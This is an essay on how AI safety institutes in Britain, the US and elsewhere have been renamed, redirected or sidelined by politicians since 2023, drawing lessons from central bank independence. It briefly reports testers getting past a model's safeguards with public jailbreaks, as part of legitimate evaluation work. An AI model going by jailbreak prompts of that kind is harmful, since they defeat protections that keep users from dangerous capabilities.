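# Protecting AI safety institutes from political reversal with lessons from sovereign wealth funds and central banks

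## What are AI safety institutes, and what would insulating one mean?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now lists it under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Union does comparable work through an AI Office.

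Most AI safety institutes are young and small, and in several countries the government can rename one, move it or change its task without asking the legislature. Governments have faced a similar problem with money. A central bank issues a country's currency and sets its short-term interest rates, and a sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil or other resource income. Politicians can benefit quickly from interfering with either, by pushing for cheap credit before an election or spending the fund's savings, while the public suffers the consequences later. Many countries therefore have rules that limit such interference. Politicians may be similarly tempted to interfere with an AI safety institute, because an unwelcome test result causes trouble now, while any harm from ignoring it would come later.

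### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute's main work is testing models. A developer gives the institute access to a model, and the staff set it tasks that would reveal dangerous skills, then try to break the safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those skills. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes an early American example, the November 2024 report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, compared them with those of an earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models, and found improvement in every area. They also got past the safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

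A month later, on December 18, 2024, the same institute published its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the full model on December 5, thirteen days earlier, which suggests that the test had little influence over the release.

Institutes also test models that are already on the market. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so testers don't need permission. The British AI Security Institute used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro to measure how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Governments can use such findings to estimate roughly how long they have before a capability that a few firms control is available to everyone.

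The rest of the institutes' work is research, tools and advice. The British institute wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists risk classification, evaluation, policy research and work on national security threats among its tasks. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and to red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. Institutes mostly advise ministers in private, but the British institute's directors addressed the prime minister publicly in November 2026, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

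### What they cannot do

Outside the EU, an institute generally cannot make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. The American body's task list refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers. The body signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release. Japan's institute is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

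Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute had no legal power to demand the models. It regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work with a request.

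The EU is the exception, because Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). The Office may do so when the provider's documents don't show whether the model complies with the law, or when it is investigating a Europe-wide risk. The Commission may demand access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

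### What each institute rests on

A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties. If it rests only on an executive decision, another executive decision can undo it. The legal footing of the five bodies in late 2026 was as follows.

| Body | Host | Legal footing | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Executive decision, 2023 | None; voluntary agreements |
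| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Executive decision, 2023 | None; voluntary access |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024 for the Office; statute (AI Act) for its powers | Access, restriction, recall and fines, mostly through the Commission |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Executive decision, 2024 | None; guidance and evaluation |
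| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Statute (AI Basic Act, Article 12), since January 2026 | None of its own; the ministry investigates and fines |

Some of these hosts are less settled than a table can show. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that two White House officials are co-managing the American body at the commerce secretary's invitation, and that three of its senior staff are due to move to the White House and report to them. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, and its secretariat is in IPA, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but the institute is older than the law, whose purpose article is about promoting the research, development and use of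 AI (Japanese Law Translation, 2025).

South Korea comes closest to having an institute with its own law. Both CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) and OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) say the Act established the institute. But as Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the bill. The Act gave a legal basis to a body that the government had already created. Article 12, as the Assembly first passed it, also permits the minister of science to operate such an institute but does not require it. A minister who let the institute decline would find that harder to justify than his British counterpart would, but he would not obviously be breaking the law. The Act also seems to leave the institute's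 powers unsettled, since ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) calls for amending the article so that the institute can evaluate systems already in use and publish its findings.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers in the table, and it is part of the Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act gives the Office power over companies but does very little to separate it from the commissioners above it.

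### Reversal, insulation and independence

A body's *mandate* is its task and the limits on that task, as set by whoever has the authority to do so. CAISI's mandate, for instance, is to focus its national security testing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also includes representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a body that does measurement.

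*Political reversal* means a change to a body's task, leadership, funding, publications or influence that politicians make for political reasons rather than because of its performance. When Britain renamed its institute in early 2025, the responsible minister wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and explained that the change brought it "into line with public expectations". That is a political reason, but the term does not imply that a change was unwise. Ministers answer to voters, the mandate was theirs to set, and an institute with limited staff may do well to concentrate on the gravest risks.

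*Insulation* is any rule or arrangement that makes such a reversal slower, harder or more visible, even if it doesn't make it impossible. In July 2026 the British prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and broke up the department that had housed it. The government announced both changes in a single fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). If an act of Parliament had fixed the institute's location, he would have had to go back to Parliament before moving it. He might well have won, but opponents would have had time to object and he would have had to give reasons. At the end of November, the institute's web pages still named the old department as its host.

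*Legal independence is* the independence a body has on paper, and *actual independence* is what it has in practice. A central bank governor who has a seven-year term by law, but resigns in the second year after a telephone call from the president, had legal independence without actual independence. A body can also have actual independence without legal independence. If an institute with no statute publishes an awkward result about a company its government is courting, and nobody loses a job or a budget over it, the institute has some actual independence. But that independence depends on the restraint of the people in office and may end when they leave.

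### Independent of whom, and good at what?

People who call for an "independent" AI tester can mean independent of the government or independent of the companies whose models it tests. Competence is a third quality, and a tester can have any one of the three without the others.

Britain's institute is the clearest example of one that is competent but close to government. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office, using figures from September 2025, lists more than 200 staff at the British institute, about 90 of them technical experts, and 31 at the Japanese one, some of whom also hold other posts. Until the end of September 2026, the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed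 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The prime minister benefits from having someone close by who understands the tests, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish the tester's judgement from the government's.

South Korea shows nearly the reverse. Its institute now has the firmest legal basis of the four national bodies, but it began with eight people on loan from ETRI and a plan for about 30, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported when it opened. A legal basis does not hire engineers. (Japan's prime minister, for his or her part, has proposed to close the staffing gap without touching the legal one, by growing the institute there to roughly Britain's size.)

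Safety institutes also need independence from the companies they test, and voluntary access makes that harder. If a developer can stop sharing models whenever it likes, a tester has a reason to keep the developer happy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". The British institute has deepened a research partnership with Google DeepMind, one of the companies it tests, and CAISSI's mandate makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. This doesn't prove that either institute has softened a report, but the incentive exists. A law that protected an institute from ministers would not change that incentive, though one that guaranteed access to models would help.

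Distance from government and distance from industry can conflict. A body funded by fees from AI developers need not worry about the finance ministry cutting its budget, but it may be vulnerable to pressure from the developers.

### Who has made the comparison before?

The idea of treating AI as central banks treat money is not new, but it has mostly remained a suggestion. *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (June 2023), from the American radio programme Marketplace, asked whether a structure like a central bank could govern AI. It described the appeal as shared expertise, because central banks around the world see a financial crisis in similar terms and act accordingly. The analogy was not about protection from politicians, which is the feature that matters most for an AI safety institute.

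A closer match in design is the Federal AI Safety Commission recommended in AIPolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, a set of proposals for the US Congress. The commission would have seven members, fourteen-year terms and its own source of funds. The board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has the same defences, with seven governors serving fourteen-year terms and funding that does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. The campaign group ControlAI also wants an independent agency, which it would create by turning the American institute into a statutory regulator outside the Department of Commerce.

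In 2026 a different financial model gained more powerful supporters. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to a federal regulator. A Lawfare article, whose author had proposed a FINRA for frontier AI in April, describes how the idea then progressed. Google adopted the structure in June. In July the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar industry-funded standards body, and Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary had helped develop a proposal for a regulator on this model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* objects that industry funding raises immediate concerns about incentives, and notes that it is unsettled whether such a body would have guaranteed access to models or depend on each developer's discretion.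 FINRA's design mainly addresses how an industry can pay for its own supervision, whereas the institutes' problem is closer to one that central banks have had to solve, which is how to survive a hostile president.

Sovereign wealth funds hardly figure in this debate. Their lessons, and most of those from central banking, have to come from separate literatures on oil revenue and inflation. Applying them to a body that tests AI models therefore means arguing by analogy, and each step needs checking.

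## How has politics changed these institutes since 2023?

Britain and the United States started their institutes in the same month, by executive decision and with almost the same name. Three years later, the British institute has more than 200 staff, and in November 2026 the prime minister read its warnings aloud to a parliamentary committee. The American institute has been renamed twice, has had no permanent director since July 2026, and has lost much of its freedom to publish. Neither institute has a basis in statute, so a difference in legal status does not explain why they have fared so differently.

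### The American institute drops "safety"

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. She served for a year and stepped down soon after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was about to lay off staff. NIST and the Commerce Department did not respond when Fortune (2025) asked about the reports. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told the magazine that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security immense.

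The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That September it published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's accompanying statement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

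The tests may have been sound, but a reader abroad could fairly wonder whether the centre would have published the opposite result as eagerly. NIST's list of the centre's announcements names only Chinese models among those evaluated since 2025, although the centre reported on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in late 2024. This may have an innocent explanation, since the Chinese models were open-weight, while a tester may have to negotiate with an American developer over what to publish about a closed model.

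### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove him, which observers attributed partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The administration had a separate dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In the department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

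The two accounts differ mainly over who made the decision. If the first is right, the reversal was purely political, since four days is too short for poor performance to be the reason. The second account implies that the department changed its mind about an appointment, as employers sometimes do. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because no rule required anyone to give a reason.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt, and *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that it left the agency with no permanent head while Washington was reconsidering how to police the most advanced models. Arvind Raman, who also runs the rest of NIST as its director, became acting head, a department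 spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*).

### June 2026: the publication halt and the export controls

Trump signed an executive order on June 2 telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. CAISI is not part of any of the three agencies. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work that CAISI already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 9.

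The Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results with other agencies. The administration worried that people might use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a precise account of what a model can do for attackers is useful to them. But the halt applied to model reviews in general, so it would have held back reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

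In the same week, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. This was the government's most drastic step yet against an AI model. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick signed the letter and that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. In Transformer's account, CAISI played a small part. Fall was briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, competed to decide the outcome. CAISI also played a small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

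CAISI published no assessment, so nobody outside government can tell whether its tests supported the export controls, contradicted them or were irrelevant to them. If officials had overruled their own testers, the halt would have kept the public from finding out.

CAISI had defenders. OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it a week before the Journal's report. On June 26 Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported the new security work but asked them to let CAISI publish as far as possible. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director and the halt. He also asked why the department had removed documentation of CAISI's testing agreements with technology companies. Transformer reports that the department removed the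 documentation in May and that it covered xAI, Google and Microsoft.

Khanna's letter also cites press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, although Trump's own 2025 AI Action Plan required CAISI to do so and, where appropriate, to publish its findings. The halt was never complete, however. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released from June onwards: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI worked with the British institute on the Kimi assessment. Two documents on good practice followed, one open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

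### Closer to the president

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and on September 29, 2026, he signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). CAISI then took its present name, CAISSI. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Within days, his new task force was telling developers they must report security incidents involving their models.

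On November 8 the Associated Press (AP), citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Reuters reported that two White House officials were co-managing the center at Lutnick's invitation, which suggests that the arrangement went further. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry.

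Others argued that proximity to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's trouble in June was its distance from the people making decisions, which supports this view. British experience also lends it some support, since the institute there gained influence while its technology chief was advising the prime minister. But British ministers have let their institute go on publishing. In Washington, the office that wanted the reports stopped was part of the White House, so more attention from the White House could also mean more restrictions.

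Personnel changes have since made the direction harder to predict. Trump replaced Cairncross on November 19, with conflicting reports about whether he resigned or the White House fired him (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over, at least on an acting basis. Her arrival does not by itself lift the halt. Democrats won control of Congress the same month, so from January 2027 they will be able to issue subpoenas, whereas Khanna could only write letters.

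### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It had not done so two years later, when Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged the next prime minister to keep the promise. Labour did keep the institute, and by 2026 the institute's chief technology officer was also advising Keir Starmer in Downing Street.

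Renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 narrowed its task less than it first appears. The minister's *Letter AI Security Institute* dropped bias and freedom of speech, but warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He sent the letter to Parliament, put a copy in the libraries of both Houses and promised further updates, so members who disliked the change had a signed statement to challenge.

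Andy Burnham became the third prime minister to oversee the institute in the week of July 23, 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). AI was not among his priorities, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, written shortly before he took office. Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office that month. On September 7, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting it had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Informal arrangements can leave a body exposed to ministers and make it hard for anyone else to question.

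The most serious interruption came from abroad. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to put American review before British testing. The request came from the office of Cairncross, then national cyber director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official said the models belonged to American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1.

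On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented this as a softer American line on international safety work. The familiar figure of 17 days is the gap between those two newspaper reports, and the interruption itself was probably longer. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model, and an opposition leader had asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Nothing had changed in Britain's own arrangements between June and September that would have caused this. The two countries' testers had worked together on Kimi K3 in July, but that was an open-weight model.

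### The letter of November 29

In their public letter to Prime Minister Burnham, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, say that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, and are similarly cautious in saying that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also see "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that the methods will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

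Burnham received the letter on a Sunday and read two passages from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Downing Street published the whole letter that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, called it "a global asset" and set out four principles for international talks, including checks on developers by independent experts.

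The government published the institute's alarming warning within a day, but this does not prove that the institute is independent, because the warning also suited the prime minister. He was preparing to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and had promised in September to put AI at the top of its agenda. He also told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as a serious flaw in a model that his government had just bought. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described the institute in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder, and the letter did not make its position any easier.

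### What each government spends

Published figures for CAISI's budget appear to conflict. The AP reports $10 million a year, which it says is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 and says the British institute has almost six times as much.

The $15 million figure adds one year's share of a loan to the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI for the year. The loan is $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The two ratios then imply similar British budgets of $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million), so a budget between those amounts would roughly fit both.

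| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Regular yearly money | $10 million | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from the two ratios |
| With the loan | About $15 million | No loan reported |
| Staff | Probably under 70, inferred | More than 200 (September 2025) |

The American staff number is an estimate. Transformer reports that Britain has more than three times as many staff, and dividing Britain's 200 by three gives about 67. The British count is from the previous autumn, so the true American figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Even so, Britain seems to spend well over 1.5 times as much per employee as the United States does, loan included.

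These sums probably affect the quality of the work. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The same article rates CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who heads its safety work. The difference is therefore more likely due to a lack of money and authority than a lack of skill, although the companies may have chosen to credit only the British institute.

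The loan is also less secure than an appropriation. When it ends, CAISI's funding will fall back to $10 million unless Congress provides more, and no official will have to announce a cut.

### Seven channels of reversal

Political reversal has affected these two bodies through seven channels. The table includes some changes that are mild or have a reasonable defence, because the same channels could be used to make worse ones.

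| Channel | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Task and name | New names in 2025 and 2026; published model tests concentrate on Chinese systems | New name in 2025; bias and free speech dropped |
| Leadership | Burns out after four days, Fall after three months; an acting head since July 2026 | No known political removal |
| Money | Small appropriation topped up with a temporary loan | Growth under governments of both parties |
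| Publication | Halt on model reviews in June 2026, with exceptions for Chinese models | No known ban |
| Reporting line | Informal reporting to a White House office | Move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 |
| Being bypassed | Classified benchmarking assigned elsewhere; marginal role in the export controls | No clear case |
| Loss of access to models | Agreements removed from the website, though testing continued | Interruption at Washington's request in autumn 2026 |

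Some channels are much more visible than others. A name change is public, but a change of reporting line may need only a conversation, and the public learned of the American one because two former officials talked to a reporter. Unnamed sources also revealed the publication halt and the request to withhold models from Britain. In all three cases, officials had acted before the public knew enough to object.

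A government can also weaken an institute by keeping it open but no longer consulting it. CAISI was left out of the June decisions without being abolished, and it could keep testing with the same staff and budget while other people decided what would happen to the models. This is easier for a government to defend than abolition, because it can point out that the institute still exists.

Political change through one channel can also make change through another easier. An acting director with a second full-time job is poorly placed to resist a new reporting line, and an institute that cannot publish has trouble showing that anyone has ignored it. The American record is therefore worse than it looks from any single row of the table.

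### Does the British case show that a statute is unnecessary?

Britain's institute has survived a change of governing party and a further change of prime minister with no more legal protection than its American counterpart. Bloomberg, quoted by Stan, describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. This is some evidence that an AI safety institute can survive and grow without a statute.

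British ministers have had their own reasons for keeping the institute. It gives them expertise they lack and more standing in international talks than a country of Britain's size would otherwise have. A Conservative prime minister founded it and two Labour prime ministers have inherited it, so neither main party can easily treat it as the other's project. This support depends on what the prime minister of the day wants, not on law. No British government since 2023 has tried to silence the institute, so nobody knows how it would cope if one did.

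The American centre, CAISI, had some of the same advantages. Its staff were able, a leading developer asked for it to be strengthened, and a Republican senator asked a Republican White House to let it publish. The halt went ahead anyway because the people who valued CAISI did not control it.

A statute might not have saved CAISI, although its supporters sometimes imply that it would have. A legal duty to publish would have forced the administration either to find an exemption, perhaps on security grounds, or to break the law, and a mission set in law would have been harder to change. Bills in Congress would write CAISI's role into law, and Transformer argues that this would help protect it from a hostile administration. But Trump could still have given the classified testing to the NSA, and Lutnick could still have imposed export controls without asking CAISI's opinion. A formal appointment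 process also doesn't guarantee that an appointee will stay. Cairncross held a post that requires Senate confirmation, and the White House replaced him within a day of the first reports.

A British statute would have had a different weakness in September, when the American government put pressure on American companies. An act of Parliament that only established the institute would have given it no right to access their models, and if the act had required access, the companies would have had to choose between British law and their own government's request.

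The British record therefore suggests that an institute can survive without a statute, but it does little to show that one can survive once ministers stop finding it useful. Burnham went from having no particular interest in AI to putting it at the top of his G20 agenda within about two months of taking office. The institute benefited from that change, but it has no legal protection if the government's priorities change again.

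## Why would a government hand power to a body it cannot easily steer?

A British prime minister who gave the AI Security Institute legal protection would limit their own power first, and later that of their successors. Politicians rarely do this voluntarily, but many have done it for central banks. Economists mostly explain this by arguing that a government can sometimes achieve its own goals better if it cannot change its mind later. Political scientists put more weight on elections, because politicians know they will eventually lose office and want their policies to outlast them. Both explanations can be true, but the first implies that a body needs protection from the government that created it, while the second implies that it needs protection from later governments.

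### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A promise is time-inconsistent when it is best to make but no longer best to keep when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. In its example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses there, because protecting them would cost too much, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

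People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, but once they have acted, the government has no reason to take those actions into account. This problem can arise when nobody is corrupt or foolish, and Kydland and Prescott stress that it arises even when the government weighs the whole future each time it decides. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but an inventor who expected that might never have started. Governments therefore grant patents for a fixed number of years, and hardly anyone proposes waiting until each invention exists to decide whether to protect it.

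### The inflation model

Kydland and Prescott also applied the idea to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983) extended it in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. A simple version with round numbers shows how it works.

Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expected, and y for output above its normal level, all in percentage points. Then

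y = π − πᵉ

The government dislikes inflation, but it would also like output to be k points above normal, because taxes and other distortions discourage people from working as much as would be good for everyone. It tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the weight on output compared with inflation. Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays normal and the loss is 4. But wages are now fixed, so a little inflation would add almost nothing to the loss while moving output towards the target. The government's best choice is inflation of 1.33, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to 2.67. Because the loss measures the public's welfare as well as the government's, breaking the promise leaves people better off, but only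 once.

People can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the promise. One more point of inflation adds π to the government's loss and subtracts λ(k − y), so the government raises inflation until the two are equal. Since nobody is surprised, y is zero, which gives π = λk = 2. Output is no higher than it would have been with stable prices, and the loss is 6 instead of 4, so the government would have done better if it had been bound to keep its promise.

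A government that cares about its reputation might keep the promise without any law. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who catch the government cheating expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. With the numbers above, cheating gains the government 1.33 now and loses it 2 in the next period, so it keeps its word if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one. In Barro and Gordon's own equations, the gain and the later penalty are the same size, so any impatience makes zero inflation unsustainable. The best that reputation can achieve is then between the ideal rule and full discretion. It is closer to discretion when the government is more impatient, as a minister with an election in six months presumably is.

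### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules, but fixed rules work badly in situations their drafters did not foresee. The argument for an independent central bank owes more to Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which proposed leaving decisions to the discretion of someone who cares more about inflation than society does. Economists call this person a conservative central banker, a term unrelated to party politics.

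With a λ of 0.1, the banker produces inflation of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Society's loss, still measured with its own λ of 0.5, is 4.08, nearly as low as under a binding promise. The banker has made no promise she would like to break, because she wants low inflation anyway.

| Arrangement | Inflation | Output above normal | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise that people had believed | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
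| Binding promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conservative central banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 | 4.08 |
| Free choice by the government (λ = 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The drawback of a conservative banker is a weaker response when something goes wrong. If a jump in oil prices would cut output by 3 points, a banker with society's preferences would let inflation rise by 1 point to limit the fall in output to 2. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only about 0.27 of a point, and output would fall by 2.7. Averaged over good and bad shocks of this size, society loses about 0.4 from her caution and gains 1.92 from lower inflation in ordinary times. With much larger shocks, the loss would exceed the gain. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, since a banker who cared only about inflation would do too little in a crisis.

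In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the economist Lars Svensson later showed how to avoid that drawback in theory. The government leaves the banker's preferences alone and sets her inflation target below the rate it wants by exactly the amount of the expected overshoot. In the example, a bank with society's λ and a target of minus 2 would deliver zero inflation and still respond fully to shocks. A finance minister might struggle to explain a negative target to the public, but the principle is useful because choosing the right mandate can partly substitute for choosing the right person.

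According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, as did the debate over the design of the European Central Bank. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, still treats time inconsistency as the basic economic reason for independence. Whether the reforms caused the low inflation that followed is a separate, empirical question.

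### Protecting a policy from the next government

Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, thinks the whole case for independence is false politics and false economics. One of his arguments is that politicians selfish enough to need restraint would have no reason to agree to it, so their agreement would suggest they never needed it.

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government wants what the public wants and still gets a bad result, so it has an unselfish reason to limit its own power. The question is harder to answer for the popular version of the argument, in which politicians print money to win elections, because they would be giving up a power that helps them. But even a selfish politician may agree to restrict a power that is about to pass to his opponents.

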